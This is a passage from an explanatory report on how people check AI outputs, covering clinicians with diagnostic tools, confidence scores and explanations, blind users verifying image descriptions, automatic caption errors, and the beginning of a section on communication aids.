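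Clinicians might still notice plausible errors later, when patients do worse than the tool predicted. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 doctors in total. Each doctor treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The doctor saw the label, decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

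The labels had no bearing on recovery in either experiment. In the first, 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it. In the second, 70 per cent recovered either way, so the drug was useless. The doctors then rated how effective the drug had been for each group, from 0 to 100.

| | Labelled "high" | Labelled "low" | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
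| Effective drug: average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the second experiment, the average doctor withheld the drug from about 25 of the 60 patients. About 70 per cent of those patients recovered anyway, the same share as among those she treated, yet she still rated the drug as fairly effective. In the first experiment, the labels would have harmed real patients. Doctors withheld a working drug from 44 per cent of the "low" group, which meant about seven lost recoveries in every 30 patients, compared with about two in the "high" group.

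Some of this would have happened without the AI, because people often credit a useless treatment when most patients get better by themselves. The labels account for the gap of about 20 points between the two groups' ratings. Vinas and colleagues accept that following the labels could have been sensible at the start, because the doctors knew nothing about the disease and had no reason to think the AI unreliable. Following them is harder to justify after seeing 60 outcomes. In the first experiment, doctors who rated the AI as more reliable didn't follow its labels any more closely than the others, so asking doctors how much they trusted the AI wouldn't have shown who was at risk.

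A real doctor would find the pattern even harder to spot, because she would see her patients' outcomes over months, mixed in with those of hundreds of other patients. To catch this kind of error, a hospital has to count outcomes for each of the tool's labels. It also needs some patients whose treatment didn't follow the label, for comparison.

### When a check is worth the time

To catch a plausible error in a single case, someone has to check the output against something else. The time, effort or outside help this takes is the verification cost. Checking pays when

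p·d·L > v

where *p* is the chance that the output is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check catches the error if there is one, *L* is the loss if nobody catches it, and *v* is the verification cost.

Suppose that 5 per cent of a tool's draft letters contain a mistake, a check catches half of them, and a missed mistake is as bad as losing an hour of the doctor's time. Checking a letter then saves the equivalent of 0.05 × 0.5 × 60 = 1.5 minutes on average. If checking a letter takes two minutes, she would do better to send the letters unchecked and deal with any consequences.

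A better tool can make checking less worthwhile even though the remaining errors are harder to see. If the developer removes the obvious mistakes, *p* might fall to 0.02 and *d* to 0.2, making a check worth only 14 seconds.

The formula leaves out the harm a check can do. A doctor may mistakenly change a correct letter into a wrong one, and a low *k* in the formula for joint accuracy reflects this loss. If she does this to 2 per cent of the correct letters, and each error again loses an hour, the average loss is 0.95 × 0.02 × 60 = 1.14 minutes per letter. This reduces the check's net benefit from 1.5 minutes per letter to about 22 seconds.

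When a mistake could kill someone, the loss *L* is so large that almost any competent check is worth doing. Doctors skip such checks anyway, partly because the effort of checking, *v*, falls on the doctor at the end of a long shift, while the patient bears most of *L*. The doctor also has to guess the chance of an error, *p*, and if she hasn't seen one for weeks, she will probably guess too low.

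People seem to weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they gain from checking. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Some saw only its answer, and others also saw an explanation. On easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers equally often with or without the explanation. On hard mazes, where following the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze, people with the explanation accepted fewer wrong answers. This reduction was larger when the explanation was easier to follow. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them more money.

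Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is partly a choice about effort. If so, designers who want an alternative to cognitive forcing can show people where *p* is high, or make the check quicker or more likely to succeed.

### Confidence scores

Many tools show their confidence in each output as a percentage or a colour. This should direct the user's attention to the outputs most likely to be wrong, but it can do so only if the confidence is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the tool is right. For example, nine in ten of the outputs marked 90 per cent should be correct.

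Calibration alone isn't enough. A tool that is right in 900 of 1,000 cases could mark every output 90 per cent. It would be perfectly calibrated, but the doctor would learn nothing about which cases to check. A more useful tool with the same accuracy might sort its outputs like this:

| Stated confidence | Outputs | Wrong | Value of checking one output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 800 | 16 | 0.6 minutes |
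| 58% | 200 | 84 | 12.6 minutes |
| No sorting | 1,000 | 100 | 3 minutes |

The last column again assumes that a check catches half of the errors and that each missed error leads to an hour of lost time. The 200 outputs the doctor has time to check would include about 20 mistakes if she chose them at random, and 84 if she chose those with low confidence.

Users follow a confidence score even when it is uninformative. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdicts on eight disputed claims, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build, or do more research. The researchers chose the claims so that the AI was wrong just as often at high certainty as at low certainty. People still used 63 per cent of the verdicts with a high score and 47 per cent of those with a low one. A badly calibrated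 score can therefore lead a doctor to accept outputs she should check.

The best clinical evidence on showing confidence comes from a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi et al., 2026). In it, 72 doctors with AI training received six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations again contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and an accuracy rating averaged from three LLMs of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

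The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. The errors were also inserted into ChatGPT's answers, and inserted errors may be fairly easy for other LLMs to catch. If an LLM makes its own mistake, models trained on similar text may make the same one, and the light could then be green.

### Declining to answer

A tool can also withhold its answer when its confidence is too low. The clinician sees a message that the case needs a person, and she judges it without being anchored by a suggestion. Orson Xu, of Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, argues for something similar in the department's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Xu thinks a health AI should sometimes warn people not to rely heavily on its answer, because developers have largely optimised generative AI to always give a coherent answer, and its fluency can hide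 the uncertainty.

Whether declining helps depends on how often the doctor is right about the cases the tool hands back. Suppose the tool with the sorted scores declines the 200 cases in which its confidence is 58 per cent. If the doctor gets 75 per cent of them right, the number of correct results rises from 900 to 934. If she gets only half of them right, it falls to 884, and patients would have been better off with the tool's answers. The cases that are hard for the tool may well be hard for her too.

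The 16 errors among the other 800 cases may also become harder to catch, because a doctor who learns that the tool answers only when its confidence is fairly high has good reason to check its answers less.

Some narrow tools already decline to give a result, as IDx-DR, the retina program, does when a photograph is too poor to grade. Software can detect a poor photograph fairly easily, but recognising that a clear one shows something unfamiliar is much harder.

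### Links to the source

If a tool summarises a patient's record, it can link each statement to the test result or note behind it. A doctor who reads that a patient's kidney function has worsened can then open the blood tests to check. Checking is quicker because she no longer has to search the record.

Irons and colleagues compared such links with other kinds of help. They showed 162 people an AI's answers to questions about three articles, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30 per cent of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and another saw an LLM's explanation of the answer.

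The published averages are enough to work out roughly how many right answers each group kept (*k*) and how many wrong ones they caught (*c*):

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | LLM explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers kept (*k*) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers caught (*c*) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
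| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |

People given the paragraphs took about eight seconds longer than people given the explanation and caught twice as many errors. They also rejected more correct answers, perhaps because the three paragraphs didn't always contain enough information to confirm them. The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance.

Explanations would compare better with the other two formats if the tool were more accurate. If the AI were right 90 per cent of the time and *k* and *c* stayed the same, people with explanations would reach about 92 per cent accuracy, against 89 with the full article and 84 with the paragraphs. But people with explanations would still miss most of the AI's errors, which matters more when missing an error is much worse than rejecting a right answer. *k* and *c* might also change, since people behave differently when errors are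 rare.

The comparison somewhat disadvantaged explanations. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but instructed that AI to justify the answer it received. An LLM instructed to look for problems might have helped people more. The participants were also members of the public with no stake in the articles.

Links are useful only if people open them. Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which only 10 to 28 per cent of people clicked on an AI's links to outside sources. In their own experiment, where the documents opened inside the same window, 64 per cent of participants opened both documents for every claim. The task probably helped, because participants had to decide whether to use the AI's verdict. Still, the contrast suggests that making sources even slightly easier to open can lead people to check more.

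Adding a written explanation to the AI's verdict made people read less of the evidence. Of the people who got no explanation, 83 per cent opened every document, compared with 55 to 57 per cent of those who got one. Yet the explanations didn't significantly change how often people used the AI's verdict. Across all groups, people used 73 per cent of the correct verdicts and 36 per cent of the wrong ones.

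*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) describes AICare, a tool with a similar design that clinicians have tested with patient data. AICare predicts risks for people with kidney failure and the risk of premature birth. It charts how the risk has changed from visit to visit and lists the factors that contributed most. The clinician can click on a factor to see the patient's own measurements over time.

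Sixteen clinicians found their work less mentally demanding with AICare and felt more confident in their diagnoses, but they were no more accurate. Senior clinicians explored the data more actively, often to challenge the prediction, while junior clinicians used the display to organise their analysis. With only 16 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest change in accuracy. But greater confidence without greater accuracy isn't clearly an improvement, and it could make a clinician less willing to recheck a diagnosis.

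A link also can't expose something the tool left out. If a summary omits a penicillin allergy, there is no statement about the allergy to click. Irons and colleagues found a hint of this problem. When an answer had to combine information from across an article, people with the full text judged it more accurately than people with the LLM explanation, and perhaps slightly more accurately than people with the paragraphs.

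### Explanations

An explanation is supposed to show the user why the tool reached its answer, so she can reject the answer if the reasons are bad. It may be a heat map over the part of an image that influenced the tool most, a set of similar images with known diagnoses, or a paragraph of text.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) compared all three. In one experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The AI classified 10 of the 12 correctly. With its help, people's accuracy rose from 69.7 to 75.8 per cent, still below the AI's 83.3 per cent.

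| What people saw | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| LLM explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The changes are in percentage points. Explanations that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong, as we would expect if explanations mainly made people more willing to agree. The LLM explanations did better overall because the AI was usually right. On these figures, they would do better than the bare answer whenever the AI was right more than about 58 per cent of the time, assuming all mistakes are equally bad. In practice, mistaking a melanoma for a mole is far more dangerous than the reverse.

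The LLM's explanations seldom invented visual features. More often, they applied a real diagnostic sign to an ambiguous case. The AI mistook one unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and the explanation cited its mismatched halves. Melanomas are often asymmetrical, so a person without training could see some asymmetry and feel that she had checked the diagnosis. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

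The results were different in the other experiment, in which 153 primary care doctors named up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph of a skin condition. Their first choice was right 11.5 per cent of the time without AI, and AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. They improved most with just the answer and its confidence (25.8 points) and least with the LLM explanation (17.7), though that difference could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy barely changed.

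Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that expertise protects doctors, who can compare an explanation with what they already know. They may be right, since 320 medical students deferred to the AI more often on the same task. But the doctors' own accuracy was low, so it could not fall much. A doctor who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis scores zero both times, so the experiment records no harm. The doctors were also more likely to defer when they saw an LLM explanation before giving their own answer.

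The one clear benefit of the LLM explanations for the doctors was that their confidence matched their accuracy better (a correlation of 0.49, against 0.08 without AI). A doctor who can tell when she is likely to be wrong can ask a colleague, even if the explanation hasn't improved her diagnosis.

### Does an explanation have to make checking easier?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only as far as it lets the person verify the answer. Explanations often disappoint because most of them describe how the software reached its answer instead of helping the person check it. A heat map, for example, shows which part of a mole influenced the software, but the user still has to decide whether that part looks cancerous.

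Fok and Weld support this with a table of 29 published results. In 24 of them, they judged that the explanation didn't let people verify the AI's answer. People and AI together did better than either alone in three of these 24, but they also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence score, so none of the 24 clearly showed that explanations produced this synergy. In the other five results, the explanation did allow verification, and all five showed synergy. The pattern is striking, but five cases aren't many, and Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations counted as verifiable.

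The newer experiments mostly fit this account. The people judging moles couldn't tell whether an "irregular border" was irregular enough to matter, so the explanation gave them a reason to agree but no way to check it. A dermatologist can look for the feature that the software names and judge it for herself. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (*Nature Communications*, 2025) found that explanations in dermatologists' own terms improved their diagnoses.

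But making a check easier isn't enough. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, the LLM explanation was the fastest way to judge an answer but the worst way to catch an error. It lowered both *v* and *d*, because people read an argument for the answer instead of comparing the answer with the article. An explanation helps someone catch errors when it points her to evidence that could show the answer is wrong. An explanation that doesn't do this can still raise her average accuracy, as it did for the people judging moles, but only by making her agree more often with a tool that is usually right.

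Some researchers would rather not give the doctor a verdict to check. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) had 25 doctors think aloud while planning treatment for complex cases of sepsis, with up to eight kinds of information from AI. These included what was unusual about the patient, what other doctors had done in similar cases, and direct recommendations. The doctors used the information to resolve contradictions and consider alternatives, and valued it most when it told them something they didn't already know. The study examined how the doctors reasoned, so it doesn't show that their patients would have done better.

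Fok and Weld's example of a good explanation is a highlighted path through a maze, which anyone can trace to confirm that the maze has an exit. But explanations stop helping when the AI's answer is that there is no exit, because there is no path to highlight, and one blocked path doesn't prove that every other path is blocked. Similarly, a radiologist can confirm that a mammogram contains no cancer only by reading the whole scan. That may be why missing marks did more damage than false ones in the eye-tracking experiment by Taib and colleagues.

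## Checking an image description or caption without sight or hearing

A radiologist who doubts an AI tool's mark on a mammogram can look at the image, but a blind person who doubts an app's description of a photo can't. Deaf people likewise can't check automatic captions by listening to the speech. In both cases the tool replaces the sense that would reveal its errors, so users must check it some other way or trust it.

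### How a photo becomes a description

The user normally takes a photo with a phone. In older apps, such as early versions of Microsoft's Seeing AI, separate programs then read any printed text, identify objects or sum up the scene in a phrase. The app puts the results in order, and the phone reads them aloud.

An app can make errors even when it has recognised every character. For *Misfitting With AI* (2024), Alharbi, Lor and colleagues interviewed 26 blind people in autumn 2023. One had used Seeing AI on a work document that gave the deadline for some paperwork as "10/01". The app read this as October 1st, but the date was January 10th.

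Newer apps, such as Be My AI, send the photo to a multimodal LLM (one that accepts images as well as text), which writes a paragraph about the photo and answers follow-up questions. *I look at it as the king of knowledge* (Adnin and Das, 2024) gives an example in which Be My AI described a photo of a man walking a dog in a park, down to his scarf and a small bridge in the background, but put his white cane and the dog's leash in the wrong hands. It also called the dog a guide dog, although nothing in the photo showed this. *VIABLE* (2026), a test for AI systems that judge visual assistants, lists other failures, such as leaving out critical visible information and giving a definite answer about a blurry photo.

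Automatic captions come from speech recognition software, which turns speech into text and adds punctuation. The words usually appear a couple of seconds after the speaker says them.

### How often errors hurt people

In 2025, the American Foundation for the Blind (AFB) surveyed 1,735 people, 1,070 of whom had a disability. Hanuschock and Silverman (2026), in *Innovation for Access*, report how many users of AI descriptions and captions said an error had hurt them.

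| | Users | Hurt by an error | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions: blind and low-vision | 290 | 61 | 21% |
| Descriptions: sighted | 332 | 29 | 9% |
| Captions: deaf and hard-of-hearing | 54 | 13 | 24% |
| Captions: hearing, with another disability | 473 | 57 | 12% |
| Captions: nondisabled | 315 | 14 | 4% |

Hanuschock and Silverman suggest two reasons for the gap in the first two rows. Blind users can't see that a description is wrong, and some of them rely on descriptions for riskier tasks, such as reading medical or financial papers. Blind and low-vision users may also come across more harmful errors because they use the tools more often. About half of them had AI describe something at least once a day, compared with 9 per cent of the sighted users. The survey can't separate these causes. The figure for deaf and hard-of-hearing users comes from only 54 people, so the true share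 could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 37 per cent.

People can report only the errors they discover. One survey respondent asked an app for the directions on a tube of skin medication and heard "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". The user noticed the error because the answer was absurd. If the app had said to apply the medication four times a day instead of twice, the user might have done so and had nothing to report. But the tablet error did no damage, and neither did an AI's misreading of some tax forms, because the user checked it with a person. So the 61 blind and low-vision users probably include some who had only a near miss.

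Someone has to compare the answers with the photos to find errors that users overlook. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison for 20 blind and low-vision people who used an app built on GPT-4o for two weeks. The app's first descriptions averaged 2.9 out of 3 for accuracy, but 22 per cent of its answers to follow-up questions were wrong, as were 35 per cent of its answers to questions about text and graphics. Many of these errors were hard to notice, such as giving a dose as 100 mg instead of 200 mg.

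The app was least reliable when people wanted a small detail or the exact words on a label, which was often why they asked follow-up questions. They still rated its trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5. An accurate first description may have made them more willing to believe the next answer. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models probably misread fewer labels.

### Touch, memory and a second opinion

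Blind people can check a description in many ways, including by sound, touch and prior knowledge. One person Alharbi and colleagues interviewed could tell beans from corn by shaking the can. Another used an app that suggested "possibly ice pop or possibly ice cream bar" for a package that clearly felt like corn on the cob. A regular at a bar knew it didn't sell the brands that Be My AI had described, and people who often use text recognition know that "dot corn" means "dot com".

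When their own senses and memory aren't enough, people retake the photo, try another app or ask someone who can see. One person asked a transport service driver what colour their shirt was. Another asked Be My AI to read the extension number on an office phone, then called that number to see whether the phone would ring, but the call went to a school counsellor.

Checking with a second app doesn't always show whether a description is right. When one user photographed a room, one app described a clock and another described a hat, and the user was left unsure whether either was there.

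These interviews show how people check, but not how many errors they catch. Hong and Kacorri (2024) measured that in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, with 12 blind and low-vision people in their homes. Each participant photographed 15 packaged foods and drinks twice. An older type of object recogniser named each product, and the participant said whether the name was right and how sure they were. The recogniser was right 76 per cent of the time.

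On average, participants caught 49 per cent of the tool's errors. They accepted about 96 per cent of the right names, so they weren't rejecting names at random. But when they accepted a wrong name, they felt certain or very certain 84 per cent of the time. Most also said errors weren't hard to spot. They did no better in the second round.

Some of the products, such as Coca-Cola and Diet Coke, have the same shape and weight, so participants couldn't tell them apart by touch. One participant noticed a mistake only because the app had identified two different cans of sparkling water as apricot. In some ways this was an easy test, since participants had heard a list of all 15 products and could hold each one. Touch and smell don't help with a street sign or a photo on a website.

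Participants who caught an error still had to find out what they were holding. The recogniser helped more when it gave "Don't know" as its result, which it did when its confidence was low. Participants then usually turned the product to show another side and tried again.

Users of newer apps can also ask the app whether it is sure. In Sakib, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users*, one of six interviewees liked being able to question the colour of a shirt and have the AI correct itself from red to maroon. But the AI may change its answer only because the user doubted it, as GPT-5 sometimes accepted a simulated doctor's wrong arguments in the tests by Lopez and colleagues. Models can also repeat the same answer when questioned. When a participant in the study by Alharbi and colleagues asked Be My AI whether a "hiking pole" in a photo was really a white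 cane, the app kept calling it a hiking pole.

### Comparing nine descriptions of one photo

Comparing several apps by hand takes time, and a screen reader makes it harder because the user has to hear each description in turn and remember it. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, built a system that does the comparing:

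1. The user uploads a photo and a question about it.
2. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each describe the photo three times, which gives nine descriptions.
3. Another model splits the descriptions into single facts and groups the facts that concern the same thing. "A red shirt" and "a crimson top" count as agreement.
4. The system merges the groups into one description that keeps the alternatives. It might say that a coffee table has a top of marble (56 per cent of descriptions), glass (33 per cent) or wood (11 per cent).
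5. It also writes a short summary of what the models agree on, what they disagree on and what only some of them mention.

Fifteen blind people, some of whom could perceive light, tried it on nine photos that the researchers chose because they are hard for models to describe. For each photo, a participant got one description, a list of all nine descriptions, or the merged description with its summary. They then had up to four minutes to point out anything that seemed false, speculative or a matter of opinion.

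| | One description | List of nine | Merged description and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per photo | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| False or speculative claims correctly flagged, in total | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| Sound claims wrongly flagged, in total | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| How reliable the description seemed, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

With the merged version, people correctly flagged about five times as many claims as with a single description. False alarms rose too, but more slowly. Fourteen of the 15 participants preferred the variations to a single description.

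But the fivefold increase overstates the protection, because nine descriptions contain more false claims than one. If eight descriptions call a chair red and one calls it pink, a participant who flags "pink" has caught an error she might never have encountered in a single description. The totals therefore don't show what share of the errors people caught.

The merged version is most useful when it leads the user to a check she can do herself. One participant heard that the models disagreed about whether a medicine bottle was square or round, and pointed out that he could settle this by holding the bottle. Without such a check, disagreement shows only that at least one model is probably wrong. It can also make people doubt a true claim, as when one participant flagged a correct statement about Romania on a map because only some of the models had mentioned it.

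### Why agreement isn't proof

Another participant said she felt "pretty secure" about whatever all the models agreed on. Whether she should depends on why models make mistakes.

Suppose three models each misread the dose on 10 per cent of medicine labels, and their mistakes are independent. In 1,000 photos, all three would be right about 729 times and all three wrong about once, so their agreement would be very strong evidence that they had read the dose correctly.

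Now suppose that in 80 of the 1,000 photos, glare makes a 6 look like an 8 to every model, and that the models' other mistakes are still independent. Each model still misreads 10 per cent of the labels, but all three give the right dose about 861 times and the same wrong dose about 80 times. When they agree, they are wrong 8.5 per cent of the time, hardly better than the 10 per cent for one model alone.

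Different models tend to fail on the same photos. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) shows six product photos taken by blind and low-vision people that sighted people could recognise. None of four leading models from 2024 and 2025 fully and accurately identified the product in any of them. The models may have given different wrong answers, but their mistakes weren't independent. Three answers from the same model are likely to share even more mistakes.

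A better check uses new evidence as well as a different model. One of the people Sakib and colleagues interviewed takes three or four photos from different angles, which helps if glare caused the error. Another scans the barcode first, then checks whether the AI's description matches the result. The barcode is the stronger check because the scanner looks up the product's code instead of interpreting the picture on the label.

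Descriptions can also agree and be accurate but all leave out a detail the listener needs. In *Beyond Being Accurate* (Kim, Oskiper and colleagues, 2026), ten blind and low-vision people asked questions about 3D computer models and recreated them in clay. Sighted researchers played the part of an AI and answered from prepared scripts. The answers gave participants a general impression of each object but not enough detail to specify a change to it, partly because they couldn't ask about features they didn't know were there.

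Links to the source help a doctor check a summary of a patient's record, but they are less useful to someone who can't see or hear the source. *Beyond Alternative Text* (2026) describes a tool that answers questions about scientific documents and identifies the part of the document behind each answer. According to the paper, identifying the source doesn't make the answer correct, and a blind reader may not find it practical to go back to the original PDF.

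The source can still help if the user can read it without sight. For example, a blind scientist with the numbers behind a chart could check a claimed trend herself. *Ten simple rules for non-visual, reproducible and accessible bioinformatics* (2026) treats an AI description of a chart as a first-pass aid when the underlying code isn't available, and recommends comparing models and asking colleagues.

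Knowing where an answer came from can give a person some idea of how far to trust it. *NaviNote* (2026) reports on a navigation tool that draws on notes people have attached to places. In one of 605 cases, a participant accepted the system's made-up answer about whom a statue depicted. The paper suggests telling users whether an answer came from the internet or from another user's note.

### When users blame their own photos

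Blind people sometimes blame themselves for a wrong description, which Sakib and colleagues call "self-blame bias". One of their interviewees described using the apps as "garbage in, garbage out", saying that an app can't identify an object if she gets the lighting or distance wrong. Six interviews are too few to show how common this is, but some of the people Alharbi and colleagues interviewed also wondered whether their own photography caused errors.

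They are partly right, because photo quality greatly affects accuracy. Garg and colleagues tested the four models on 1,859 product photos taken by blind people. The best model was 98 per cent accurate on clear photos and 75 per cent on photos that were blurry, badly framed, rotated or otherwise flawed. Its accuracy fell to 69 per cent on photos with more than one flaw.

But the researchers had kept only photos in which sighted people could identify the product, so when the model failed on one, the photo contained enough information and the model couldn't use it. A user who blames herself for such a failure may keep trusting the app as much as before.

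Camera guidance could prevent some of these errors. The Seeing AI app beeps as a product or its barcode comes into view, and when the user photographs a document, it announces which edges are in the frame. Several people told Alharbi and colleagues that this left them guessing which way to move the phone, and how far. Many would rather hear "move left", or "rotate" for a round bottle. In Garg and colleagues' survey of 86 blind and low-vision people, 14 made positive comments about the beeps and 27 made negative or mixed ones.

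Be My AI comments on a photo after the user has taken it, and may suggest taking another or contacting a human volunteer. Some users said it told them a photo was unclear without saying whether the light, the angle or the position caused the problem. Only six of the 86 respondents felt very or extremely confident that they knew why an app had rejected a photo.

A sighted person can help check a description, but asking one can mean giving up some privacy. More than half of the people Garg and colleagues surveyed leaned towards human help when safety mattered most. But when personal privacy mattered most, more than half would mostly use only AI, partly because they found it embarrassing to discuss personal matters with a stranger.

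AI doesn't always feel private either. In the AFB survey, 60 per cent of description users would choose AI over a human reader for sensitive information if the tool didn't save or share the images. Only 17 per cent of disabled users would do so if the tool shared the images with a technology company. An app that offers a volunteer should therefore let the user refuse.

### Marking doubtful words in captions

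Word error rate is the usual measure of caption quality. It is the number of words that the captions leave out, get wrong or add, divided by the number of words spoken. It gives every word equal weight. If someone says "Do not give the dog the blue tablets," dropping "not" and dropping one "the" both produce an error rate of one in eight. One AFB respondent wrote that a single skipped word had almost killed their dog. Another got the wrong date for their citizenship ceremony.

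For *Are Caption Metrics Broken?*, Thompson, Waller and colleagues (2026) asked 216 deaf and hard-of-hearing people to rate captions on clips from live television. The viewers gave similar ratings to automatic captions and to the broadcasters' own, which were probably written mostly by people. Word error rate matched viewers' ratings fairly well for the broadcast captions but much less well for the automatic ones, so a broadcaster can't assume that automatic captions with a low error rate will satisfy viewers. The ratings can also mislead, because a viewer who can't hear the speech may give a high mark to a sentence that reads smoothly but is wrong.

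Caption users in the AFB survey were less impressed, and 64 per cent of them thought human captions were better than AI ones. This may be because they also used captions in meetings and conversations, where the software has to process unfamiliar accents and background noise. One respondent said captions on video calls with a grandmother went wrong when her roommate had the television on.

Speech recognition software can estimate how likely each word is to be correct, so captions could mark the doubtful ones. *Tailored Real-time AR Captioning Interface for Enhancing Learning Experience* (2025) describes students who liked having these words marked with red squiggly lines because they knew the lines from word processors. *How Users Experience Closed Captions on Live Television* (2024) cites a study in which hard-of-hearing people were more receptive to such marks than deaf people, some of whom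 reacted negatively. This may be because a hard-of-hearing person can sometimes listen again for a marked word, while a deaf person may have no way to check it, though the study's result doesn't establish the reason.

Marks also take effort to read. Thompson and colleagues note that many deaf viewers follow the captions and the picture at the same time. Someone who stops to wonder about an underlined word may miss the next line or what the speaker is pointing at. The software also won't mark a wrong word that it gave a high confidence score.

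Slower captions might contain fewer mistakes, because the software could use later words to work out an unclear one. One deaf or hard-of-hearing respondent to the AFB survey would accept a delay in return for better accuracy. But Thompson and colleagues found that delay makes captions worse for viewers, especially the 7 to 12 seconds typical of live American television. A few seconds might be acceptable in a lecture, but in a conversation the reader could lose her chance to reply. She can also ask the speaker to repeat a date or write it down, but only if something makes her suspect it is wrong.

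### Compared with what?

A blind person can reasonably use a description that she can't fully check, because her alternative may be no information at all. Suppose she has four cans of soup that feel identical. An app that reads the label correctly 75 per cent of the time is far better than picking at random, and a mistake only means eating a different soup. Sakib and colleagues interviewed a woman who would double-check a medicine but didn't care whether a can held Coke or Pepsi.

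With medicine, a user can often wait until someone else can read the label. A wrong description can then be worse than none, because it leads her to take something she would otherwise have left alone. The same is true of food allergies. An app confused canned pears with canned peaches for one person Garg and colleagues surveyed, whose husband was very allergic to peaches. Even so, more than 45 per cent of respondents said they would mostly use only AI to read a medication label.

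Help from a sighted person is also an imperfect standard. The helper may not be available, and has to choose what to mention. Garg and colleagues found that paid workers who described blind people's photos didn't always identify the product correctly. A helper can also take over the decision. One person Alharbi and colleagues interviewed insisted on a back-and-forth when someone read a form aloud, and wouldn't "just let that person take over".

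With an app, the user can keep more of the decision. One participant in the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues made clay sculptures and asked the app to describe them part by part so that he could learn how a sighted person might interpret them. A participant in the experiment by Chen and colleagues often posts photos on social media and worries about whether they are suitable. He learned from one model's description that the dragonfly in a photo was out of focus, and thought he would have missed this if he had used only ChatGPT. Both men got information they couldn't get by touch, and could still decide what to do with it.

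For riskier tasks, a narrower tool may be a better choice than one that gives more fluent descriptions. Some of the people Garg and colleagues surveyed had stopped relying on AI for medicines and used ScripTalk, which gets its information from a radio tag on the package. It can't describe other kinds of objects, but it can provide the dose without interpreting a photo of a curved, shiny bottle.

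## Communication aids and whose words they produce

A blind person often has nothing to compare an app's description with, but someone who uses software to speak can compare its suggestions with what she wants to say. Correcting a wrong suggestion can take so long that the conversation moves on, though, and reading suggestions can change what she wants to say.

Augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) is communication by means other than speech. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, count signing, picture boards and speech-generating devices as AAC. On a speech-generating device, the user selects letters, words or symbols, and a synthetic voice speaks them.

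Only the user can judge whether a sentence says what she means, so nobody can measure the tool's accuracy without asking her. Frisch, Wade and colleagues (2026) add in *It's Complicated* that the standard varies, since she sometimes needs exact wording and sometimes only the gist.

Most people speak at more than 150 words a minute. Typing on an AAC device can be much slower, especially for people who can't use an ordinary keyboard. Frisch and colleagues give 2 words a minute as an example. People who type with their eyes, by resting their gaze on one key after another, usually manage fewer than 10. At 8 words a minute, a 12-word sentence takes a minute and a half. Users can prepare sentences in advance, but then they lose the chance to respond to what someone has just said.

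### From the next word to the whole reply

**Next-word prediction** is the most modest kind of help. The program offers a short list of suggestions, which older programs base on at most the last four words. The user still types or picks every word, and she can delete a wrong one before telling the device to speak. Reading the list takes time, though. *Adapting Large Language Models for Character-based Augmentative and Alternative Communication* (2025) cites research in which word predictions made people faster or slower, depending on how and when the predictions appeared and how people typed.

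**Abbreviation expansion** saves more typing. Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues (2024), in *Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users*, describe SpeakFaster, a Google system that works like this:

1. The user types the first letter of each word in her sentence.
2. After every letter, an LLM receives the letters and the conversation so far, and suggests five full sentences.
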